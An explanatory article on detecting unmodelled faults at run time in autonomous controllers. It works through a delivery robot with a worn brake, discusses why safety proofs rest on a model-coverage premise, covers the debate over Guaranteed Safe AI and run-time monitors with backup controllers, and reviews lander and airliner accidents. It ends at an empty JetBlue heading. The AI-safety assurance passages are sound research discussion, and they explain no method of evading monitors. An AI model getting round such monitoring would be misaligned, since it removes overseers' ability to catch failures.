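# Detecting Unmodelled Faults in Autonomous Controllers at Run Time

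## Controllers, models and faults

An autonomous controller is a computer program that operates a machine without a person choosing each command. Such controllers steer delivery robots, fly drones and keep spacecraft pointed at Earth. The machine and its surroundings form the controlled system, which engineers call the plant. The machine's parts wear, jam, leak and drift. Fault detection is the branch of control engineering that deals with noticing these defects while the machine runs. Designers prepare for many of them by listing them in advance. An unmodelled fault is a defect missing from both that list and the controller's description of the machine, which makes it harder to prepare for.

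### The control loop

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot's work as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. For the study of faults, it helps to split thinking in two, which gives four stages: sense, estimate, decide and act. The robot collects raw readings from cameras, laser scanners and motors, and combines them over time into an estimate of its position and speed. It then chooses a manoeuvre and turns it into commands for motors and brakes, and the resulting motion produces the next readings. The stages can run at different rates. In the textbook's example of a four-rotor drone, the planner updates about 10 times a second, while the lower-level flight controller updates about 200 times a second.

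A model of normal behaviour describes how the healthy controlled system responds to commands. Many controllers use such a model both to estimate the system's state and to choose commands. For estimation, the model predicts the effect of the last command, and sensor readings then correct that prediction. To choose a command, the controller runs candidates through the model and picks one based on its predicted result. A model that overestimates the brake's strength can therefore distort the speed estimate and make the controller start braking too late.

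The specification is the written statement of what the system must or must not do, such as "do not hit anything". Before deployment, designers check that the controller obeys it on the model, though any proof holds only as far as the model is accurate. During operation, they can use it to limit the commands the controller may issue or as a rule to check. The specification can also have gaps. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues describe two ways a service can fail: it departs from its specification, or the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

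Gammelli and colleagues credit feedback with keeping execution robust despite disturbances and a mismatched model. For example, a robot that slows less than expected brakes harder in the next control cycle. This helps safety up to a point, but it also makes a weakening part harder to notice, because the controller may keep compensating until a situation requires the part's full strength.

### A delivery robot with a worn brake

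A small delivery robot, for example, might run its control loop ten times a second. If the robot is moving at v metres per second and the controller commands an acceleration u, the model predicts a speed of v + 0.1u a tenth of a second later. Pavement joints, wheel slip and sensor noise make the measured speed differ from this prediction by a random error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s per step. We assume these errors are independent from one step to the next.

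Now the brake wears until it delivers 70% of the deceleration that the controller commands. The model has no variable for brake wear. At a command of -2 m/s², it predicts a change in speed of -0.20 m/s, but the real change averages -0.14 m/s. The residual, defined here as the change the sensors measure minus the change the model predicts, averages +0.06 m/s while the robot brakes at that command. When the robot coasts or speeds up, the residual averages zero, as it did when the brake was new.

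Engineers do not all define "fault" and "failure" the same way. The standard glossary of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, defines a fault as an "unpermitted deviation" of some property from its acceptable condition, and a failure as a permanent interruption of the ability to perform a required function. NASA's draft *Fault Management Handbook* (2012) instead defines a failure as "unacceptable performance of an intended function" and a fault as a cause of that failure inside the system. The handbook warns that requirements often confuse the two. In what follows, a fault is a defect in a part and a failure is the loss of a required function. The robot's worn brake is a fault once it falls out of tolerance, and a failure occurs when the robot cannot stop within the required distance.

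NASA defines an anomaly as *unexpected* performance, which may or may not be unacceptable. An odd power reading is an anomaly but not a failure if no function is lost. Coolant running out on schedule is a failure, but it is not an anomaly because it was expected. A monitor, a component that observes the running system and raises an alarm, can look for either anomalies or failures.

Fault isolation, which means working out which part is faulty, is separate from detection. If the robot's model ignores slopes, a downhill gradient of about 3.5 degrees also adds 0.06 m/s per step, so a few residuals from one stop are not enough to distinguish a bad brake from a hill. Letting the robot coast can distinguish them, because a hill still affects its speed when the brake is not in use.

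### Listed faults, margins and the rest

Some faults have their own entry in the design. *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) gives the motion of a drone as

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + E f(k) + d(k)

where x is the drone's state at step k, u the commands, f the faults in its actuators (the parts that produce motion) and d an unknown disturbance. The matrices A and B describe the healthy response, and E describes where the faults enter. A similar term in the equation for the measurements stands for sensor faults. Because f has a place in the equation, software can estimate its size and correct for it. The delivery robot's designers could have done the same by writing v + 0.1bu for braking, with b for the strength of the brake. Wear would then be one more number to estimate, and b would drift from 1 towards 0.7.

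Other faults fall under a general margin, such as the disturbance d, which stands for whatever the other terms leave out. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) has a noise term that explicitly covers "unmodeled degradation". A margin absorbs small faults without anyone recognising them. If the robot's brake had lost only 3% of its strength, the residual at a command of -2 m/s² would average 0.006 m/s, far below the noise, and the stopping distance from 2 m/s would increase by 3 cm, which is too little to need an alarm. But margins are meant for disturbances. According to the glossary *terms of references*, traditional control systems bring a machine back to normal after a disturbance but not after a fault, and even fault-tolerant control accounts only for "some class of specified faults".

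The remaining faults are unmodelled. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) formally defines this case as one in which the machine's true condition lies outside the designers' set of modelled hypotheses. The brake at 70% is an example. A single residual of +0.06 m/s looks like ordinary noise because it is only 1.2 standard deviations from zero. However, the error is biased in the same direction whenever the robot brakes, which would not be expected from random noise. The boundary of this category is slightly imprecise. According to the paper, if an unlisted fault behaves almost exactly like a listed one, it is more reasonable to report the listed one.

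A model cannot practically list every possible fault. Hamscher and Davis (1987), in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, point out that the number of ways a component can fail grows quickly with its physical complexity, even without counting combinations. Modellers also leave some faults out deliberately. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare advise them to omit very unlikely failure modes, because a model that includes everything becomes too slow to reason with. This advice is sensible, but it guarantees that some real faults will be missing.

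### Checking the rule and checking the prediction

Suppose the robot is travelling at 2 m/s when a pallet blocks the pavement. A healthy brake stops it in 1.0 m at -2 m/s², the hardest command available. The controller relies on that figure and starts to brake 1.2 m from the pallet. The worn brake needs 1.43 m, so the robot hits the pallet at about 0.8 m/s, between the eighth and ninth updates after braking began.

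The first monitor to consider checks only the rule "do not hit anything". In *Runtime Verification* (2026), lecture notes on checking running systems against specifications, Bollig allows a monitor three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. If a rule forbids something forever, the monitor cannot return true just because no violation has occurred yet, unless a model of the system rules out any later violation. Without such a model, the verdict is inconclusive at each of the first eight updates and false at the ninth, when the crash occurs. The monitor has worked as designed, but the crash is the first evidence it can use.

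A monitor that checks the prediction can collect evidence of the fault from the first update. After eight steps, the residuals add up to 0.48 m/s on average. Random error alone would give a sum with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 × √8, or 0.14 m/s, so this total is about 3.4 standard deviations from zero. The evidence is therefore available before the impact, though how large a sum should trigger an alarm is a separate question.

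The evidence comes too late to help in this stop, because with no other brake and no room to steer, the robot was going to hit the pallet from the moment it began to slow. More useful evidence came earlier in the day, from a single gentle stop at a kerb. At -1 m/s², the residual averaged +0.03 m/s, and the stop from 2 m/s lasted about 28 updates instead of 20. The residuals summed to 0.84 m/s against a random spread of 0.26 m/s, again more than three standard deviations. The rule-checking monitor reported no violation because the robot didn't hit anything.

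A specification monitor can also forecast violations. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) aims to build a monitor that raises an alarm when a safety violation is imminent, while allowing for uncertainty in both the system and the observations. Forecasting requires a model, though, and errors in the model carry over into the forecast. If the robot used the figures for a healthy brake to predict where it would stop, the predicted stopping point would be short of the pallet until about the fourth update.

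Model monitoring checks whether a model's figures still hold. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows the system's behaviour and raises an alarm when that behaviour departs significantly from the model, because guarantees derived from the model may then no longer apply. Conformance is the agreement between observed behaviour and what a model allows.

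### Exposing a fault that nobody described

Struss (2008), in *Model-based Problem Solving*, detects a fault when a model of the correctly working system, a set of observations and a set of goals cannot all hold at once. If the design is sound, the model already guarantees the goals, so it is enough to check whether the observations contradict the model.

In a sound design, therefore, any observation that violates the goals also contradicts the model, but many observations contradict the model without violating the goals, such as the slow halt at the kerb. This is the basic reason to expect that checking observations against the model will reveal trouble sooner than checking them against the goals. When measurements are noisy, however, a monitor can only estimate the probability of a contradiction, and it can be late or wrong.

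The test also doesn't depend on a description of any particular fault, such as a brake failure. Hamscher and Davis illustrate this with a circuit of adders and multipliers. When every input is zero, a certain output should be zero, and any other reading is a discrepancy, whatever the cause. The programmer needs to know how an adder works, but not how it fails. A method that models only correct behaviour can therefore detect faults that no expert anticipated. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) contrasts this with diagnosis from fault models, which take a great deal of time to build and cannot diagnose novel faults.

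Stanley (2010) is more guarded in *Model Completeness Assumptions*, probably rightly. He writes that a serious fault will *probably* affect some aspect of normal operation and so show up even though nobody modelled it. But a program that must isolate the fault by choosing from its list of known faults will choose a wrong one. Detection also depends on the fault affecting something the model predicts, so a worn brake does not change the residual if the robot never brakes.

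The opposite weakness is that Struss infers a fault from a contradiction, which is valid only if the model describes the healthy machine correctly. *UAV-SEAD* (2026), which presents a dataset of anomalies in drone flights, notes that model-based methods often perform poorly on small drones because the models are incomplete and unmodelled disturbances act on the aircraft. Similarly, the delivery robot may stop just as badly on a wet pavement with a perfect brake. The alarm would still be useful, since the controller's figure for stopping distance is wrong either way, but a mechanic who inspected the brake would find no fault.

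### Predict, compare, decide, respond

In *Model-Based Reasoning*, Davis and Hamscher call the interaction of prediction and observation the fundamental paradigm of troubleshooting. A monitor on a running machine needs two more steps, judgement and action.

It uses the last estimate, v, and the last command, u, to predict what the sensors should read. For the robot, the prediction is v + 0.1u. The difference between the prediction and the actual reading is the residual.

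The detector then decides whether the mismatch is large or persistent enough to count as a fault. *AI Space Cortex* (2025) describes a robot arm whose diagnosis software, MONSID, checks at every time step whether its model's values are consistent. MONSID declares a fault only when an inconsistency exceeds set limits on size and duration. On a flight mission, engineers would tune those limits to balance false alarms (alarms raised while the system is healthy and the model fits) against missed faults.

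The last step is the response. According to NASA, it must take effect before the damage spreads, even after the monitor's delays. It does not always have to wait for a diagnosis. A spacecraft often enters a safe mode first and engineers look for the cause afterwards, which helps when nobody anticipated the cause. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers record, for each condition they monitor, the assumption at stake, the signal and its update rate, the decision rule, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event. For the delivery robot, the assumption is that the brake delivers what the controller commands, and the signal is the measured speed, updated ten times a second. A reasonable response would be to cap the speed at 1 m/s, with the next hard stop as the deadline. Even the worn brake stops the robot from that speed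 in 0.36 m.

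## Why a safety proof does not cover an unmodelled fault

The delivery robot with the worn brake could have left the factory with a correct mathematical proof that it never hits a pallet, and it would still have hit the pallet. The proof is about a model of the robot, and it applies to the robot itself only if the robot behaves as the model describes. The worn brake makes that assumption false.

### The form of the argument

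Written out, the argument that a proved controller is safe runs like this:

1. Every behaviour that the model allows satisfies the specification.
2. Every behaviour of the real system is one that the model allows.
3. Therefore every behaviour of the real system satisfies the specification.

A behaviour is a complete record of how the system changes over time, such as the robot's position and speed at every tenth of a second. Let M be the set of behaviours the model allows, R the set the real system can produce, and S the set that satisfies the specification. The safety argument has two premises, M ⊆ S and R ⊆ M, and concludes that R ⊆ S, where ⊆ means "is contained in". The proof establishes the first premise. The second can be called the coverage premise, because it requires the model to cover everything the real system can do.

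In the model, stopping from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), so the robot, which starts braking 1.2 m from the pallet, always stops with 0.2 m to spare. The worn brake does not change that algebra, so a proof checker would still accept the proof. But the robot can now slow at 1.4 m/s² when commanded to slow at 2 m/s², and M does not include that behaviour.

The robot can still be safe when the coverage premise is false. With the brake at 85%, it stops in 1.18 m, just short of the pallet, even though the model rules out that behaviour too. The argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. In this example, the conclusion becomes false when the brake falls below about 83%.

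*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) states the argument more generally. It separates an abstract guarantee, which holds for a model, from an operational guarantee, which holds for a real system in its environment. An assumption is a condition that must be true for the abstract guarantee to carry over to the real system. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 and tagged each by subject. Modelling accounted for 53.8% of the tags, sensing and perception together for 8.5%, and faults and tampering for less than 6%. They suspect that many analyses rely on an unstated assumption that sensing is accurate. Engineers are unlikely to monitor a condition that nobody wrote down.

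*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that in an open and changing world, even a bigger proof cannot establish the coverage premise. Reasoning inside a model cannot show what the model leaves out, and adding detail only produces a larger model with the same limitation. The paper allows exceptions for tightly bounded problems. For example, a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and a model can include them all. The premise is then certain for the arithmetic only. The paper adds that the circuit's timing, temperature tolerance and behaviour under faults would each require extending the model.

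### How a defect breaks the coverage premise

The worn brake is the simplest case, in which the model has a wrong parameter. If the designers changed the braking deceleration in the model from 2 m/s² to 1.4 m/s², the model would match the robot again. Under a new proof, the robot would have to start braking 1.63 m from the pallet to keep its margin.

The strength of a brake that fades as it heats up depends on how much the robot has braked in the last few minutes. Two stops from the same speed, with the same command, can therefore turn out differently. A model that tracks only position and speed has no state variable for recent braking, so no single value for brake strength fits both stops.

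Other models are missing a transition. Engineers often describe a machine as a set of modes, such as driving, braking and parked, with rules for moving between them. Suppose the robot's model lets it leave the parked mode only after a command to drive. Engineers can then easily prove that a robot parked on a slope stays there. But if the parking lock slips, the robot rolls away without a command. The model does not include that transition, and recalculating the brake's strength would not add it.

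A sensor's readings can also stop matching the robot's true state. Suppose the wheel sensor begins to miss a quarter of its pulses, so that a robot with a target speed of 1.5 m/s actually travels at 2 m/s. While it cruises, every reading fits the model, and a monitor that enforces a limit of 1.6 m/s finds no violation. Stopping from 1.5 m/s should take 0.56 m, so the controller adds its usual margin of 0.2 m and starts braking when the pallet is 0.76 m away. The brake is healthy, but stopping from 2 m/s takes 1.0 m, and the robot hits the pallet at nearly 1 m/s, faster than with the worn brake. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that a monitor is valid only if the system correctly translates physical states into the events that the monitor observes.

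Finally, a proof about a control program assumes that the processor carries out the instructions as written. If a failing memory chip changes the stored margin of 0.2 m, the robot is running a program that nobody verified. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that attackers have already compromised formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. If the monitor runs on the same processor as the controller, one defect can disable both.

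*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) proposes safety limits that physics enforces whatever state the software is in. For example, the robot's motor might be geared so low that the robot cannot drive faster than 1 m/s on flat ground. A memory fault could not remove that limit. But gears can break too, so this approach replaces an assumption about the computer with a simpler one about a mechanism, which is often an improvement.

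### The price of a more permissive model

Designers can make the coverage premise, R ⊆ M, more likely to be true by building a model that allows more behaviours. A sound over-approximation allows everything the real system can do, and possibly things it cannot do, so it is less exact.

For the robot, the designers could replace "the brake delivers the commanded deceleration" with "the brake delivers at least a fraction b of it". The model attaches no probabilities to the values in this range, so the proof must hold for all of them, and the result depends on the weakest brake. Suppose the robot's scanner cannot recognise a pallet more than 1.2 m away and the designers keep the margin of 0.2 m. The robot must then stop within 1.0 m at a deceleration of 2b m/s², so v²/(4b) can be at most 1.0, and the highest speed the designers can prove safe is 2√b m/s.

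| Weakest brake the model allows | Highest provable speed | Time to travel 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 m/s | 8 min 20 s |
| 90% | 1.90 m/s | 8 min 47 s |
| 70% | 1.67 m/s | 9 min 58 s |
| 50% | 1.41 m/s | 11 min 47 s |
| 25% | 1.00 m/s | 16 min 40 s |
| 0% | 0 m/s | never arrives |

To allow for a brake that delivers only 70% of its full force, the robot has to drive about 16% slower. That seems a reasonable trade for avoiding the collision, but the robot has to drive slower on every trip, even when its brake works perfectly.

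Each added allowance lowers the provable speed further. A downhill gradient of 3.5 degrees reduces deceleration by another 0.6 m/s². If the model allows for both that slope and a 70% brake, the highest provable speed falls to 1.26 m/s. If it also allows for a wheel sensor that misses up to a quarter of its pulses, the controller must keep the measured speed below 0.95 m/s. These three fairly modest allowances would limit a healthy robot on level ground to less than half its original speed, and the model would still not cover the slipping parking lock.

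The bottom row of the table shows that if the model allows the brake to fail completely, the robot is safe only when it stands still. Every useful model therefore has to exclude some faults, and its designers must choose them using engineering evidence that the proof cannot supply.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe another way to handle doubts about a model, which is to bound the probability that it is wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, and a proof covers n steps, then the real system satisfies the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The delivery robot takes 288,000 steps in an eight-hour shift, so an ε of one in a million gives a lower bound of only about 75% for the whole shift. Raising the bound to 99.9% would take an ε of about one in 290 million. The formula is correct, but somebody has to justify the value of ε, and there are no failure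 records to estimate it from for faults that nobody has listed.

### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

These questions are central to an argument about how to make advanced AI safe. Dalrymple and colleagues use the name Guaranteed Safe AI for a family of approaches that share three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. Relative to the world model, a verifier either proves that the system satisfies the specification or bounds the probability that it does not. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone is not enough for dangerous systems, since testers can miss a serious flaw.

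The coverage premise is part of their definition, which says the world model should include all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them. They accept that this is hard. Their main defence is that any safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They also want engineers to watch a deployed system for signs that the world model is inaccurate, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over, because simply switching off the controller of a moving car is unsafe.

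Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, objects that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. His main example is the lander that took NASA's Perseverance rover to the surface of Mars in 2021. By his account, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. They had no such guarantee for the landing itself, or even against a defective transistor in the lander's computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk. He expects that proofs about physical systems will at best cover rough approximations of their behaviour over short periods.

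Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He wants formal verification among the methods used for safety, but he thinks a world model only moves the problem, since somebody must still show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent that effort asking directly what could go wrong. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supports the research, but it too calls sound abstractions of physical laws "challenging to construct".

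Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, has replied to both critics. She agrees that a model never matches the world perfectly, but points out that a sound over-approximation does not need to. She also limits the claim to fields with solid science, such as electricity grids, and does not expect the method to produce a safe chatbot. One of her examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was hard to model, so the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, although nobody had proved a bound on its error. Ammann suggests that a run-time monitor could detect when the real ball's behaviour departs from the approximation and switch the robot to a backup controller.

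Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded. He said planning for run-time monitoring was an excellent idea, but entirely pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee.

### Whether a monitor can complete the guarantee

The safety guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues define is relative to a world model, so a monitor can still do useful work by checking, while the machine runs, that the model covers what is actually happening. If the guarantee were unconditional, the designers would already know that the robot could not hit a pallet, and a monitor would give them no useful information.

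A safety proof also makes run-time monitoring easier. Suppose the designers have proved that the robot is safe at 1.67 m/s if the brake delivers at least 70% of the commanded deceleration. A monitor can estimate this percentage at each stop and raise an alarm when it approaches 70%. Without the proof, the engineers could still measure 75%, but they would not know whether to stop the robot.

Researchers have built systems that check at run time whether the conditions behind a safety proof still hold. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) deals with vehicles that perceive their surroundings through a neural network, which is very hard to verify. Its method analyses the rest of the system to find which estimates from the network would keep the vehicle safe, then checks the network's outputs against that condition during operation. In *Confidence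 Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues write the conditions for safety as a logical formula, monitor each assumption separately and combine the results into one level of confidence that the guarantee still applies. In two case studies, the combined monitors predicted safety violations. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses ModelPlex to derive run-time checks from a verified model of what the controller may do.

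Adding a monitor to a conditional guarantee does not make the guarantee unconditional. The monitor must detect the violated assumption early enough, and the fallback controller must work on a machine that is already damaged. These are also assumptions about physical equipment, and an unmodelled fault can violate them too. If a brake cable snaps during an emergency stop with no earlier sign of damage, the monitor cannot detect the fault in advance, and a fallback controller that relies on the same brake cannot help.

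The faulty wheel sensor shows how a monitor can be wrong even when it has plenty of time. During a stop with a healthy brake, the true speed falls by 0.20 m/s per step, but the sensor misses a quarter of its pulses and registers a fall of 0.15 m/s. The monitor therefore estimates that the brake is at 75%, which is above the proved limit of 70%, and raises no alarm. But when the sensor reads 1.67 m/s, the robot is travelling at 2.23 m/s and needs 1.24 m to stop. If the pallet is 1.2 m away, the robot hits it at about 0.4 m/s. The proof is valid and its stated condition holds, but the designers did not include the accuracy of the speed sensor in that condition. Krentsel and colleagues warn that monitors derived from the same model may inherit its omissions, and they recommend that operators review the monitors and add independent measurements. Timing the robot between two fixed points would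 be enough to expose the faulty sensor.

Checking the premise answers part of Hatfield-Dodds's remark. Monitoring a conditional guarantee is worthwhile, and it probably makes the robot much safer than a proof or a monitor alone would. But Hatfield-Dodds is right that people who need the monitor do not have a guarantee about the machine. Much of the dispute seems to come from using "guarantee" for both the conditional claim and the claim about the machine.

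### Results from the Safeguarded AI programme

The largest planned test of these ideas on physical systems was Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began under Dalrymple's direction. In April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to develop quantitative safety guarantees for uses such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing. One Oxford project aimed to coordinate the millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries that Britain's power grid will have to manage. Its researchers said that a lack of safety guarantees had kept grid operators from adopting the AI methods involved.

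The programme then changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had advanced faster than he expected, and that the programme would build general tools for mathematical assurance "instead of narrowly targeting assurance for cyber-physical system control". ARIA later dropped a planned second funding round for physical applications, although existing projects continue to their scheduled end. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight new projects that share £22 million and will try to prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

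ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity. It has not reported that world models of physical systems failed, so the change does not show that the critics were right. But it does mean that a large planned test of the coverage premise will not take place.

The clearest successes are in software. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann points to HACMS, an earlier American military programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. This is strong evidence about resistance to hacking, but not about worn or broken parts. Proofs about software are becoming much quicker to produce. Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify parts of the Signal messaging protocol in a four-week project, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally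 verifies part of Signal protocol*.

Making proofs easier to produce helps establish M ⊆ S but not R ⊆ M. Ammann, who now directs the programme, expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and their surrounding assumptions as verification scales up, and she wants people to audit these carefully. She includes run-time monitoring as an extra layer of defence. One of her longer-term aims for physical systems is to certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together as a single system. That certificate would have its own coverage premise, and its model would have to include the ways the monitor and the backup can fail.

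## Four accidents in which software met conditions it did not expect

The delivery robot is invented, but investigators have documented four real accidents in which software acted on false information or false assumptions. Two landers crashed, one on Mars and one on the Moon, and two airliners suddenly pitched down while cruising, injuring people on board. The designers of all four machines had planned for faulty equipment.

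### Schiaparelli, 2016

Schiaparelli was a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars. A motion sensor measured how fast the lander was rotating, and the onboard computer added up those rates to estimate which way it was pointing. A radar measured the distance to the ground. The computer calculated the altitude by multiplying that distance by the cosine of the estimated angle from the vertical.

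On 19 October 2016, the ExoMars lander's parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander began to swing about 2.5 times a second. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the inquiry's report, describes how the rotation briefly exceeded the range of the motion sensor, which then raised a flag. While the flag was up, the computer treated the lander as turning steadily at the highest rate the sensor could measure, although it was swinging back and forth. The computer's estimate of the lander's angle was then wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were nearly upside down.

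The swinging soon died down, and the error had no visible effect until the radar came on almost a minute later. The cosine of 165 degrees is about -0.97, so for a lander hanging straight down at 3.7 km, the formula gives an altitude of roughly -3.6 km.

The software did compare the changes in altitude and speed measured by the radar with those from the motion sensor, and this check failed for more than 5 seconds. However, the designers had considered only a radar fault as a possible cause. Because the lander could not land without its radar, they had programmed the computer to use the radar data anyway once a time limit passed. The computer therefore combined a correct distance with a wrong angle.

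With the estimated altitude below zero, the computer released the parachute and started the thrusters two seconds later. They fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017). The shutdown condition depended on the lander's combined potential and kinetic energy, and the large negative altitude satisfied it immediately. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at about 150 m/s.

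The inquiry found no sign of a broken component. It named four root causes:

- The parachute model predicted much gentler motion than the lander experienced.
- The sensor's flag lasted too long, and the software handled it badly.
- Engineers did too little analysis of what could go wrong during the descent.
- The project managed its suppliers poorly, and nobody recorded the flag's duration when accepting the sensor.

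The team believed that the flag lasted 15 milliseconds, but the headline of *European Mars Lander Crash Caused by 1-Second Glitch* gives one second. If the 165-degree error built up evenly over that second, 15 milliseconds would have produced an error of only about 2.5 degrees. Tolker-Nielsen concludes that the landing would probably have succeeded with the shorter flag.

A test for negative altitude would have exposed the error, since a lander under a parachute cannot be underground. A limit on sudden changes would also have exposed it, because no lander drops 3.7 km in a second. The report recommends both. The radar echoes also contradicted the estimated angle, because a radar pointing at the sky would not have received any from the ground. The inquiry thought the lander might have been able to work out its orientation from the radar and still land softly, but only if the designers had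 prepared a backup mode for this.

### HAKUTO-R Mission 1, 2023

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its first spacecraft on the Moon on 26 April 2023. The lander began its descent from about 100 km. Its computer continuously estimated the altitude from motion sensor readings, and a laser rangefinder measured the altitude directly. At first the two values agreed.

The lander then crossed the rim of a crater, passing over a cliff about 3 km high. The measured altitude rose sharply, but the estimated altitude did not. The software had a filter that rejected any measurement too far from the estimate. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the filter was meant to keep the lander stable if the altimeter broke. The filter rejected the correct reading, and the computer used no altimeter data after that.

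The lander completed its planned braking and slowed to less than 1 m/s. Its estimated altitude was zero, but it was still about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then it fell. The trade publication SpaceNews reports an impact speed of more than 100 m/s. Reaching that speed under lunar gravity requires a fall of at least 3 km, so the slow descent cannot have covered much more than 2 km.

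The filter treated a large jump in measured altitude as a sign of a broken altimeter. This was reasonable for the original landing site, which SpaceNews describes as a plain with few craters. But ispace moved the landing to Atlas Crater after the mission's critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. ispace's chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, said the filter was a deliberate choice to make the lander more robust. The software came from another company, Draper, but ispace accepted the blame because it had set the requirements.

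A simulation with the real terrain would probably have revealed the problem before launch. During the descent, the computer could have compared the jump with a map of the ground below, which would have shown a crater rim there. It could also have kept monitoring the altimeter after rejecting it. Past the cliff, a working altimeter's readings would have fallen at a rate that matched the lander's speed, and a broken one would be unlikely to match it by chance.

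A later check was also possible. If the lander was still descending at 1 m/s a minute after the supposed landing, its altitude estimate would have been 60 m below the surface. By then, however, it might not have had enough fuel to land from 5 km.

### Qantas Flight 72, 2008

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. One of its three air data units, which supply the flight computers with measurements such as airspeed, began sending short bursts of false values. Two minutes later, the aircraft pitched down and lost 690 feet. It pitched down again, less severely, within three minutes. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

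The pitch-downs came from false values for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight computers push the nose down.

The aircraft had three sensors for this angle, each connected to its own air data unit. For most quantities, the computers used the median of the three values, so one wild value had little effect. The angle of attack was an exception because two of its sensors sat close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same direction and outvote the accurate one. The computers therefore used the average of sensor 1, on the left, and sensor 2, on the right. A filter protected this average:

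1. If either value strayed too far from the median of all three, the computers ignored both and used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the stray value lasted for more than 1 second, they rejected that air data unit for the rest of the flight.
3. Otherwise, when the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next values from sensors 1 and 2 without comparing them with the median.

This procedure handled a single spike well. But if the first spike was short and another was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers included the second spike in the average. On Flight 72, the value for sensor 1 jumped to 50.6 degrees while sensor 2 gave 2.3. The computers averaged these to about 26 degrees and commanded almost the largest nose-down movement they could. For nearly two seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

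The backup computers did not prevent a second pitch-down. Each flight computer had two channels that did the same calculation and compared results, but both used the same filter. The channels sampled the data at slightly different times, and the resulting disagreement raised a fault during the first pitch-down and passed control to another computer. That computer used the same filter and commanded the second pitch-down.

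Airbus told investigators that it had assumed the filter could handle any problem in a single air data unit. The ATSB found no evidence that anyone had formally stated this assumption in the specification or the safety assessment. Airbus had introduced the flaw in 1991 or 1992, when it redesigned the filter after a problem in flight tests.

Limiting how fast each sensor's value could change would have prevented the accident or made it milder. So would comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch, the angle of its nose above the horizon. The two are close in level flight, so an angle of attack of 50 degrees would have stood out. The ATSB mentions both checks but notes that they are easier to identify in hindsight and that designers also have to avoid unnecessary complexity. Airbus later redesigned the filter again.

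Investigators never found out what triggered the false values. They concluded that the unit's processor had probably labelled the value of one quantity as another. They judged most possible triggers unlikely, including a software bug and radio interference, but did not have enough evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip.

### JetBlue Flight 1230, 2025

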